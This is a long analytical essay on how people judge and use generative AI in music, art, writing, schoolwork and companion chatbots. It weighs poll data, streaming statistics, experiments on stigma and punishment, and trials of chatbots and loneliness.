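In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how they would react to learning that AI had a part in something they liked. According to *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 71% would like a political candidate less if AI had helped write a speech they enjoyed, and 56% would react negatively if AI had written a news article they found informative. Fewer people minded AI in art. If AI had made a painting they liked, 49% would like it less and 48% would not change their view. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%.

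Pew describes people whose views would not change as expressing no opinion in either direction, but many of them may think that a song's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Those who would like the painting less may not think anyone did wrong, so their answers are closer to personal dislike than to moral disapproval.

Adults under 30, who use chatbots more than any other age group, were the most negative about AI art. Sixty-six percent of them would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%.

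Deezer, a French music-streaming company, paid the polling company Ipsos to ask 9,000 people in eight countries which uses of AI in music are acceptable, a question closer to moral judgement. Deezer (2026) reports that 54% think it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% think it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track. YouGov found a similar pattern for films, where most people accepted AI visual effects and few accepted AI actors.

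Deezer also sells software that detects AI music, so it benefits when the public worries about such music. But data from another company, Luminate, are consistent with Deezer's. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025 as people's views shifted from positive to negative, and that about a third of those surveyed were indifferent.

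### Who makes things with AI

According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans who never used AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% about a year later, while the share who used it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Most of this use does not conflict with public opinion. Writing presumably includes emails and job applications, and the people who rated AI uses for Eriksson and colleagues put drafting office emails near the most acceptable end of their scale. It is hard to tell from the YouGov figures how many people write stories or poems with AI, which readers might judge more harshly.

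For music, the available numbers come from Suno, a company whose software turns a written request into a finished song. According to Suno's figures, repeated by the music website Chaoszine, more than 100 million people have made music with the software at least once, 2 million of them are paying customers, and users make seven million songs a day.

Very few of these songs reach a streaming service. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI-made tracks a day from all generators combined, so even if Suno made all of them, only about one Suno song in 78 would reach Deezer. The two figures date from different months, and some songs will go to other sites, but most people who make a song with AI probably play it to a few friends and do nothing more with it. Neither Pew nor Deezer asked whether it is wrong to generate a silly song for a friend's birthday. For pictures and videos, the closest measure of use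 is still OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT messages that involve multimedia.

Professional artists have more at stake, including their income, and companies that sell to them have done much of the polling. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) quote a survey by Adobe, which sells AI image tools, in which 86% of 16,000 creators said they used generative AI. They compare this with a British government consultation on copyright, where 88% of the 10,112 people who replied through the online portal wanted AI companies to license creative work in all cases. Both numbers may well be true, as they argue, since an illustrator can use Adobe's software and also think that AI companies should pay for the pictures they train on. The 88% also comes from people who cared enough to answer a consultation.

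*Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) reports a survey of 1,792 creative professionals by Uppbeat, which sells music and other material to video makers. Only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable, but almost 60% were happy to use AI assistance in their own work. Those aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools. The customers of one company are not a representative sample of artists, but their answers show no sign that they use AI in ways they condemn, since the use they report is of the kind they accept.

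Artists who hide their AI use from fans may also hide it from pollsters, but software that detects AI text in published work doesn't rely on self-reports. Reimers and Waldfogel used such software in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* and found AI text in more than half of new books released in 2025. The share of authors using AI could be lower, because the number of new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, and a few people who publish a book a week could account for much of the increase. The software also can't tell whether an author was open about using AI, so covert use could be far less common than use overall.

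### Why large output is not large demand

Songs made entirely by AI now make up about half of the new music Deezer receives, but very little of what its customers hear. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives the latest figures, and Deezer (2025) gives the earlier ones. An executive gave equally lopsided figures for Apple Music in an interview described in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

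| Service and date | AI-made share of new tracks | AI-made share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, November 2025 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| Deezer, April 2026 | 44% | Under 3% |
| Deezer, June 2026 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | Over a third | Under 0.5% |

The number of uploads mostly reflects how easy songs have become to make. A songwriter who spends a month on a song has some reason to expect an audience, but someone who generates fifty in an afternoon can upload them all in case one catches on. The service then counts fifty new tracks, whether or not anybody plays them. According to AppleMagazine, citing Billboard, 65% of AI-made songs on Apple Music have never been played. It gives no figure for human-made songs, many of which also have no listeners.

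Fraud inflates both the number of AI-made tracks uploaded and the number of times they are played. Streaming services pay by the play, so some uploaders use bots to play their own tracks. Deezer classed up to 85% of the streams of AI-made tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its catalogue. Venable (2026), a US law firm, describes a musician in North Carolina who pleaded guilty to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

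The fraud figures also make it hard to tell whether real listening is growing. The AI-made share of Deezer's streams rose from about 0.5% to between 1% and 3% in eight months, but Deezer's estimate of fraud among AI streams also rose, from up to 70% in its 2025 announcement to up to 85% in the later one. If those rates applied, genuine listening to AI tracks went from about 0.15% of all streams to between 0.15% and 0.45%, so it may have tripled or not grown at all.

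The two columns in the table are not quite comparable, because one covers only new music and the other covers plays of music of any age. Suppose that songs added in the past year get a quarter of all plays, and that AI-made songs, nearly all of them recent, get 2%. AI-made songs would then get about 8% of plays of new music, which is four times their share of all plays but still far below half.

Listeners have also had little chance to choose these songs. Deezer leaves AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this is why their share of streams is so low. Spotify has a similar policy for acts whose public identity is AI-made, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). The low listening share is therefore partly a result of company decisions and doesn't measure taste alone. Labels cannot explain the low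 share at Apple Music, because as of May 2026 the app did not show listeners which songs were AI-made, according to 9to5Mac.

The pattern for books is similar to that for music, but the benefit to the audience is clearer. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books containing AI text were used less on average, mostly because of who writes them, but that the surge in releases still added to the number of modestly successful books. They estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Because the estimate is based on what readers chose, it includes the value of books that readers would have put back had they known the author used AI.

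### Listening without knowing

In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of streaming users would be wrong about their playlists (74% plus 57%, minus 100%). The groups may differ, because people who move their playlists to a new service probably have more songs than the average user.

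Many people could also have "at least one track" made by AI even if such tracks were rare. Suppose one saved song in 500 is AI-made and these songs are scattered at random. A person with about 420 saved songs would then have a 57% chance of having at least one. Deezer's finding is good evidence that people do not notice AI music, but AI music could still be a tiny part of what they hear.

Deezer's best-known figure is that 97% of people "failed" a blind test in 2025. Participants heard three tracks and said whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were AI-made rock songs and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer did not define failure. If it meant getting at least one track wrong, someone tossing a coin for each track would fail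 87.5% of the time. Participants would then have done worse than chance, which suggests that many of them made the same mistake, such as taking a polished AI song for a human one. With only three tracks, the result may have more to do with those recordings than with AI music in general.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent human artists. The 308 participants whose answers they kept could say that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI-made, or that they could not tell. When participants picked one song, they were right 60% of the time, with 53% accuracy for random pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66% for pairs that sounded alike. But they picked one song in only 57% of their answers, and none of their other answers was correct, so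 they identified the AI song about a third of the time. People who had played an instrument for many years did better.

In the largest test for pictures, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers in late 2024 to tell 24 human-made images from 26 AI-made ones. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 participants. The median participant got 60% right. Participants also named their favourite picture, and 47% of those with the most negative opinion of AI art chose an AI-made one. Choosing at random would have produced 52%, so their hostility to AI art made little difference to which picture they liked best.

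Most of these people did not know that they had chosen an AI picture. In every opinion group, at least 33.5% of participants chose an AI-made favourite that they believed was human work, so no more than about 14% of the most hostile group could have chosen an AI picture while believing that AI had made it. The blog's readers are not typical of the public, and the AI pictures were probably better than what most people see online because they came from people who make such art as a hobby or a job.

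Chen and colleagues also found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This estimate compares answers from the same person and adjusts for differences between pictures. People may take their enjoyment as a sign that a human made the picture, or they may enjoy it more because they already believe a human made it. Either way, someone can keep disliking AI art while enjoying a good deal of it, because the AI pictures they recognise are mostly ones they dislike.

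### What a label changes

Labelling pictures at random lets experimenters separate the effect of the work from the effect of beliefs about who made it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 participants rated 28 images, half labelled AI-made and half human-made. The images labelled AI-made scored lower on average, with the biggest drops for how expensive and how skilful they seemed. The effect was medium-sized (*d* = 0.51), meaning that the average drop was about half as large as the typical variation between participants. If the drops followed a bell curve, about 70% of participants gave lower ratings to the images labelled AI-made, compared with the 50% expected if the labels had no effect.

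The effect of an AI label also depends on how much thought people give the work. *Where does the bias begin?* reports an experiment in which people judged pictures either under a heavy mental load or with more deliberate thought. Under the heavy load, pictures labelled human-made averaged 5.39 and those labelled AI-made 5.27. With more thought, the difference was about four times as large. If music works the same way, a label on a song will matter little to someone listening while cooking.

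Researchers disagree about whether these labels reveal a prejudice against AI or a preference for human effort. *Struggle Premium* (2026) cites research in which the human label raised ratings and the AI label did not lower them. In the experiment on mental load, however, more deliberate thought lowered ratings only for pictures labelled AI-made. The distinction matters for interpreting the polls because people can value human effort without thinking that AI art is wrong. In the survey that *Struggle Premium* reports, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work, but they did not have to spend any money.

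When rating images blind, participants in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* could not reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they liked the AI images more. This shows that quality is not the main objection.

### Choosing it on purpose

Someone who objects to AI music but knowingly plays it is clearly acting against their own judgement. Polls suggest that many people expect to avoid it. *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star*, by the consultancy Bain, reports a 2025 survey in which about 62% of US consumers said they were less likely to engage with music made wholly or partly by AI, or would not engage with it at all. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users, or about 45% of all respondents, said they would listen to fully AI-made music at least once. Since 54% of all respondents called a fully AI-made track by their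 favourite artist unacceptable, the two groups need not overlap. Even if they do, listening once out of curiosity would hardly be hypocrisy.

Answers about future listening are also less reliable than they look. In 2025, 66% of Deezer's streaming users said they would listen to AI music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening if they came across it. The two figures total 106%, so at least 6% gave both answers. Some may have meant they would try it once and skip it afterwards.

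A few AI music acts have found paying fans. DW reports that one, Breaking Rust, reached number one on a US chart of country song downloads in November 2025, and that a record label signed another, Xania Monet, for $3 million. Downloads are now a small part of the music business, so a song can top such a chart with few buyers, and some of them may not have known the music was AI-made. The Velvet Sundown had a million monthly listeners on Spotify before the band described itself as a "synthetic music project".

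Deezer may soon provide a better measure of deliberate choice. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) announces a switch, due by the end of the year, that will remove AI-made tracks and artists from a user's search results. In the company's latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter such music out. If far fewer turn the switch on, some will not have found it in the settings, and others will have little need for it because Deezer already keeps AI-made songs out of its recommendations.

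## What predicts whether people use what they disapprove of?

Deezer's filter will show how many people who object to AI music avoid it when doing so takes only a tap. For AI in general, psychologists have already compared people's moral objections with their use months later. Objectors used AI less, but not all of them abstained, so something besides moral objection must also affect who abstains.

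### How much a moral objection reduces use

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello, Cote and colleagues, reports four studies of moralization, the process by which a preference becomes a conviction about right and wrong. The team first examined American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified food and vaccines, which have both faced well-known moral opposition. Another version of the paper reports that moral language surged after the launch of products such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

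The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were outright opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning that they would still object if the use proved safe and beneficial. Most also objected to a little of it as much as to a lot, and thought it wrong regardless of local custom. Psychologists treat these answers as signs of a moral objection. In an early version of the study, which covered four uses, most opponents of AI-made art, AI companionship and legal AI objected regardless of the risks and benefits.

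If most people who object to the least popular use would do so regardless of evidence that it is safe, those people make up between 22% and 44% of Americans. Under the same assumption, the range for the most popular use is 3% to 6%. Michael Inzlicht, a member of the team, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

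Consequence insensitivity is hard to measure with a hypothetical question. A woman who says she would oppose AI companions even if they proved safe may not believe they ever could, in which case she is still answering about unsafe ones. When Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed people's written reasons, the moralizers mostly gave practical ones. The team concludes that a moral reaction often lies behind practical arguments, but some of these people may have had practical worries that the question failed to remove. Mun and colleagues' participants seemed far more willing to change their minds, although the form prompted them to name a condition for doing so.

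The researchers also tested whether people judge each use of AI separately or hold one general opinion about all of them. A single underlying factor fitted the answers best, so someone who condemns AI art is also likely to condemn legal AI. This factor explains why some people mind nearly all uses more than other people do. It is compatible with the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that qualities such as dishonesty and unnaturalness predict a use's rating, because their equation explains why the average person minds some uses more than others.

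In the final study, participants from two of the surveys returned after 75 and 573 days to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. A moralization score one standard deviation higher in the earlier survey was associated with 42% less AI use. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average person and someone who moralizes AI more than five out of six others do.

The 42% is a difference between people on one task, not a fall in anyone's use over time. Its practical size depends on whether it refers to the amount of use or the odds of use. If it refers to the amount, and the average participant used AI for ten pieces of grading, the more moralistic participant would have used it for about six. If it refers to the odds, and the average participant had a 50% chance of using AI, the more moralistic participant would have had about a 37% chance. In both examples,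 the more moralistic participant would still use AI fairly often.

The long interval makes it unlikely that people remembered their survey answers and acted to match them. But something else could have caused both the objection and the reluctance, such as having found chatbots confusing before the survey. Few people would condemn using AI for a grading task like this one, so the study shows that a general objection to AI carries over to a fairly innocuous use. It did not test whether people who condemn AI companions avoid them.

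### Personal benefit and experience

A factor can explain why people use AI in ways they disapprove of only if it raises use among those who disapprove. Researchers have mostly studied what correlates with use among people in general, which is easier but may give a different answer. For example, many students use AI to save time and see nothing wrong with it, so their use doesn't show whether saving time also leads students who disapprove to use it.

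Personal benefit is the most obvious candidate. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that students' intention to use AI had a correlation of 0.389 with expecting it to improve their performance, 0.576 with their overall attitude to using it, and 0.284 with habit. Taken separately, these correspond to about 15%, 33% and 8% of the variation in intention. The correlation for expected benefit varied widely between studies, from −0.033 to 0.703. "Attitude" in these studies covers trust and liking more than moral judgement, and intending to use AI is not the same as using it.

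*Generative AI in Higher Education* compares beliefs and use across groups of students at Middlebury College in Vermont. In groups where the share who believed that AI improves their ability to learn was 10 percentage points higher, the share using AI was 4.8 points higher. Overall, 68.5% of students believed that AI improves their understanding of course material, but only 37.4% believed that it improves their grades. Some students may use AI because they think it helps them learn, while others may think so because they already use it, and the survey cannot separate the two.

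Experience probably narrows the gap between disapproval and use more than it widens it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who have experience with a use of AI tend to find it more acceptable, so people who start out uneasy may stop disapproving instead of continuing to use AI and feeling guilty. That would leave fewer experienced users who disapprove. But the causation could also run the other way, with disapproval keeping people from gaining experience.

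### What people will pay to punish an AI user

Other people's disapproval could also deter use. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies, with a total of 1,219 participants in three countries, in which participants thought that people who did a task with AI had worse moral character, deserved their results less and would make less attractive partners for cooperation than people who did it without. The effects were large, and participants' belief that AI users had made less effort accounted for all of them. This kind of disapproval should therefore matter most for schoolwork and art, where people expect effort. Talking to a chatbot out of loneliness involves no obvious task to shirk, though people may object to it for other reasons.

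Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend money to punish AI users. Workers in the UK counted emojis in crowded grids for £1, plus 20p for each of five puzzles they solved. Some had a button that showed them an AI system's answer, which was always correct. A representative sample of 491 British adults then received 40p each, which they could spend on destroying the bonuses of workers who had solved all five puzzles. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and nobody gained from it. Each person made 13 such decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them, picked at random.

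| Puzzles solved with AI | Share of bonus destroyed when use was visible | Share destroyed when the worker reported the use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| One | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Two | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Three | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| Four | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| All five | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Punishment rose steadily with AI use, even though the researchers had provided the button and pressing it broke no rule. Niszczota and Grützner summarise the result as the destruction of 36% of full users' earnings, but this is a share of the £1 bonus, or about 18% of the worker's total pay. People also destroyed 9.8% of the bonuses of workers who had no access to AI, so only about 26 percentage points can be a response to its use. The median share destroyed was lower than the average, at 20%, and cost the punisher 4p.

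Regular AI users increased their punishment less steeply as the worker's AI use rose. Age made no significant difference. The worker's task was counting emojis, which is dull and takes no skill, and people may react differently to AI in an essay or a song. Each person also judged every level of AI use, which may have made it seem more important than it would in ordinary life, but an analysis of only each person's first group of decisions gave similar results.

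None of this shows that the prospect of punishment makes people use AI less. The closest evidence comes from Middlebury, where students' stated likelihood of using AI was 39 percentage points lower under an explicit ban than when a course placed no limits on it. But students were predicting their own behaviour, and 19% of them found their courses' actual rules unclear.

### How stigma can lower admitted use more than actual use

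Niszczota and Grützner's experiment also shows why people might keep using AI but stop admitting it. When others can see whether a worker used AI, using it for all five puzzles loses her about 36p on average, compared with about 10p for not using it. When others see only her own report, she loses about 32p if she admits full use and about 12p if she claims no use, so lying saves her 20p. She would lose the same 12p if she truthfully reported no use, because others can't tell whether she is lying. Disapproval then gives her a reason to deny using AI, but no extra reason to stop. People do distrust claims of no use, but this adds only about 2p to her loss.

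The same could happen on a campus. Suppose 60 of 100 students use AI for essays and all 60 admit it. The university then starts to treat AI use as shameful, so 5 students stop and 25 of the other 55 start to deny it. A survey would now count 30 users, half as many as before, although use had fallen by only a twelfth. Interviews and surveys suggest that people do hide their use in response to stigma.

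*Stuck in a Spiral* reports interviews with 19 computing students about how they felt using AI in their courses. Shame seemed to affect who they let see them use AI more than whether they used it. Several described a cycle in which they used AI, felt guilty, resolved to stop, and used it again when a deadline came, "because you just have to turn this assignment in", as one put it. Some compared the cycle to addiction, though the interviewers hadn't introduced the word. Students also felt ashamed in courses that allowed AI. One who was embarrassed to be struggling avoided her professor's office hours and asked AI for help instead, so shame may sometimes increase use. About half of the students used AI daily, and because the study had no comparison group, it can't show how many others had felt guilty and stopped.

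Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*, surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students about hiding AI use. Students who saw more stigma, more risk or less clarity in the rules were more afraid of what others would think of them. Perceived risk had a stronger link to this fear (0.34) than stigma (0.29) or unclear rules (0.18). Among students with the same sense of psychological safety, those one standard deviation higher in fear scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the intention to conceal. Students who felt psychologically safer intended to conceal less. But students answered all the questions at once, and hiding AI use may itself have made some of them more fearful. The survey also didn't measure whether stigma had led anyone to give up AI.

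Workers hide their AI use too, and not always out of shame. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals who used AI for work at least weekly, none of them in an organisation that explicitly banned it. Some thought that removing the signs of AI from a document proved their expertise. Xia and colleagues also cite a figure of 53% for employees who do not disclose their AI use to their employers. Some of these employees may stay silent out of pride or because nobody asked.

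People's willingness to tell others they used AI also varies with the attitudes of those around them. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with 52 complete responses, mostly from educated, heavy users of AI in the researchers' own networks. Respondents could be proud of work and still hide the AI's part in it. One explained, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Pressure can also come from supporters of AI, as one lecturer was unwilling to share a failed AI experiment with enthusiastic colleagues.

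Researchers could test directly whether secrecy increases use by giving people an AI tool and telling a random half that others will see when they use it. Niszczota and Grützner came close to this test, but they recruited workers only until they had at least one for each level of use, so the groups were not designed for such a comparison.

### Because everyone else does it

Students may do something they think is wrong because they believe their classmates do it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* cites a survey by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon that asked Dartmouth College students about their own AI use and their peers'. For explaining difficult concepts, 66.4% said they frequently used AI, and students thought 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%.

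The difference between students' reported use and their estimates of their peers' use is small for a use that few people condemn and very large for one that many condemn. As at Chicago, students may be hiding their own use or overestimating their peers' use. If they are overestimating, publishing accurate figures might relieve the pressure to join in, but if they are hiding their own use, accurate figures would confirm their suspicions.

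In the same survey, 39.9% of Dartmouth students felt that they had to use AI on out-of-class assignments because so many of their peers did. Some of them would presumably be happy if nobody used it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and several colleagues use the term "collective trap" for situations like this, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that nobody did. Their example was TikTok and Instagram. Many college students valued these apps while their friends were on them, but would have preferred that everyone leave, themselves included.

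A hypothetical student would want £50 to give up AI for a term while her classmates kept using it, because her essays would look worse beside theirs. But she would pay £10 for the whole class to give it up. A researcher who looked only at her use, or at the £50, would conclude that she values AI highly. The researcher would detect the trap only by also asking what she would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to stop.

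Nobody seems to have asked both questions about AI companions, AI-written schoolwork or AI art. The closest study, by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), examines how social forces shape parents' decisions about AI in education. *Generative AI in Higher Education* cites it as evidence of a rat race, in which some parents adopt AI because other families do. A rat race alone doesn't establish a trap, because the parents might still be glad that AI exists. Dartmouth's 39.9% has the same limitation, since people can feel obliged to use something without wishing it didn't exist.

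A trap is much more likely for some uses than for others. Students compete for grades, so those who obey an AI ban are at a disadvantage if others ignore it. Illustrators who refuse to use AI may lose work to faster rivals. A trap seems less likely to explain AI companions, because people without a chatbot partner are not disadvantaged when others have one. Listeners likewise lose little by avoiding AI songs that others play.

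### Excuses

The belief that everyone else does it can also serve as an excuse, and it was one of the justifications students gave Kim and colleagues. Excuses may let people continue something they would otherwise give up, but people may also invent them afterwards. One computing student in *Stuck in a Spiral* thought some of her peers used pessimism about jobs to justify relying on AI, but she was guessing at their motives. A better test would record students' excuses at the start of a term and check whether those with more excuses used AI more by the end. So far the evidence comes almost entirely from interviews.

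### Age

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults by age group. The two middle columns of the table below, calculated from the paper's totals, give the smallest possible share of each group that both uses chatbots and expects AI to harm society, and the share that would do both if chatbot use and that expectation were unrelated.

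| Age | Expect AI to harm society | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Share of users who say chatbots hurt their own creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 66% | 31% | 14% | 32% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 61% | 34% | 0% | 24% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 42% | 19% | 0% | 16% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Age affects use much more than it affects opinion. People aged 30 to 49 and those over 65 are almost equally pessimistic, but the younger group is nearly three times as likely to use chatbots. Under-30s use chatbots at nearly the same rate as people aged 30 to 49, but are nine points more pessimistic. Part of the difference in opinion is that more older people are unsure; 21% of over-65s gave no view on AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of under-30s.

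The last column is the best evidence that age is related to a gap between people's views and their own behavior, because it covers only people who use chatbots. Young users are about three times as likely as the oldest to say that chatbots hurt their creativity. This is not a moral objection, but it becomes steadily more common in younger groups. The data can't show whether age itself matters or whether younger people use chatbots for more creative work.

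Surveys don't prove that the under-30s who object to AI art are the same ones who use AI to make images. In Pew's 2025 survey, 66% of under-30s said they would like a painting less if AI had made it. In the 2026 survey, 34% of under-30s used chatbots to create or edit images or videos. These shares add up to 100%, so it's possible that nobody in the first group used chatbots this way. Some of the 34% may also have only made minor photo edits, such as removing a stranger from the background.

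### Which predictors have the best evidence

Evidence about a predictor is stronger if researchers measured the predictor before the behaviour, observed the behaviour instead of asking about it, and used a sample that resembles the public. It is strongest if they randomly varied the predictor, but no study here did so and then recorded actual use. The ranking below therefore involves some judgement, particularly about the predictors in the middle.

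| Rank | Predictor | Apparent effect on use | Best evidence | Only correlations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strength of moral conviction | Lowers it | Survey, then a grading task up to 573 days later | Yes, but conviction came first |
| 2 | Personal benefit | Raises it | Pooled studies of students' intentions | Yes |
| 3 | Expected punishment | Lowers it, or drives it out of sight | Experiment on punishing; students' predictions under imagined rules | Not for the punishing itself, but its effect on use is untested |
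| 4 | Age | Higher among the young, as is pessimism | National survey of 5,119 adults | Yes |
| 5 | Experience | Goes with more use and less disapproval | Ratings of 100 uses; milder punishment by regular users | Yes |
| 6 | Belief that others do it | Probably raises it | Dartmouth students' reports of themselves and their peers | Yes, for the students |
| 7 | Being able to hide it | Unknown | Interviews and one survey about intending to conceal | Yes |
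| 8 | Excuses | Unknown | Interviews | Not even a measured correlation |

Moral conviction comes first because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues observed behaviour long after measuring it. It is also the only predictor in the table that concerns disapproval itself, and it narrows the gap between disapproval and use. The evidence is weaker for factors that might widen the gap, partly because researchers rarely separate users who disapprove from users who don't. Personal benefit ranks second because researchers have measured it in many studies and the pooled link is moderate, although results vary widely between studies. A study of students who already condemn AI-written essays could easily find that fear of falling behind their classmates matters more.

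## How harmful are companions, AI-written schoolwork and generative art?

Some objections to AI do not depend on its consequences, but many people are uneasy because they expect it to hurt someone, and researchers can test that expectation. People fear that companions will leave their users lonelier and dependent on software, that students who let AI do their work will not learn, and that artists will lose their income. The first two fears are mainly about harm to the user, while the third is about harm to someone else.

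### Companions over days and weeks

Talking to a companion chatbot seems to make people feel better for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted with one every day for a week reported feeling less lonely after each session than before it, and less lonely than a control group on most days. The chatbot also helped them more than they had expected.

Trials that measure loneliness after several weeks find little lasting benefit from companion chatbots. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved mood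 more than journaling did but had no more effect on loneliness. The researchers stress that this does not show that chatbots do harm.

The comparison may also have favoured human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. First-year students also have plenty of potential friends nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* offers some support, finding that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with fewer human ties. But this was a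 survey at a single point in time, so the less lonely people may have been more willing to try AI.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

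A much larger trial makes a sizeable average effect on emotional health over one month unlikely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm, joking and ready to claim feelings. People found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session, but by only four points in the twentieth. The warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI company in future, but made no measurable difference to emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way.

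Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. But they sorted everyone into four groups according to whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so the 23% could include people whose answers merely fluctuated. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The figure was one in 11 for people who talked to a warm version about emotional subjects instead of a cold one about politics. Warmth and intimacy do seem to raise the risk, but most of the 23% would probably have shown the pattern anyway.

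### Heavy use and ordinary use

In the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People assigned personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot.

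In the most cited result, participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with real people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link with dependence was about three times as large as the link with loneliness, on scales of similar length. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their starting level would not catch that. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the slight average fall in loneliness as well as ChatGPT could.

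Participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Evidence about much heavier users comes from OpenAI's own records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most people's conversations were neutral or about a task, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. This suggests that emotional dependence on ChatGPT, where it occurs, is concentrated in a small group.

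Ordinary use may do some small social harm too. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mostly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Those who gave AI up for two weeks saw more people in person and became less lonely than the other group by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The effect was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but not for those who had used AI more each day. In written answers, about 8% of the abstainers described asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

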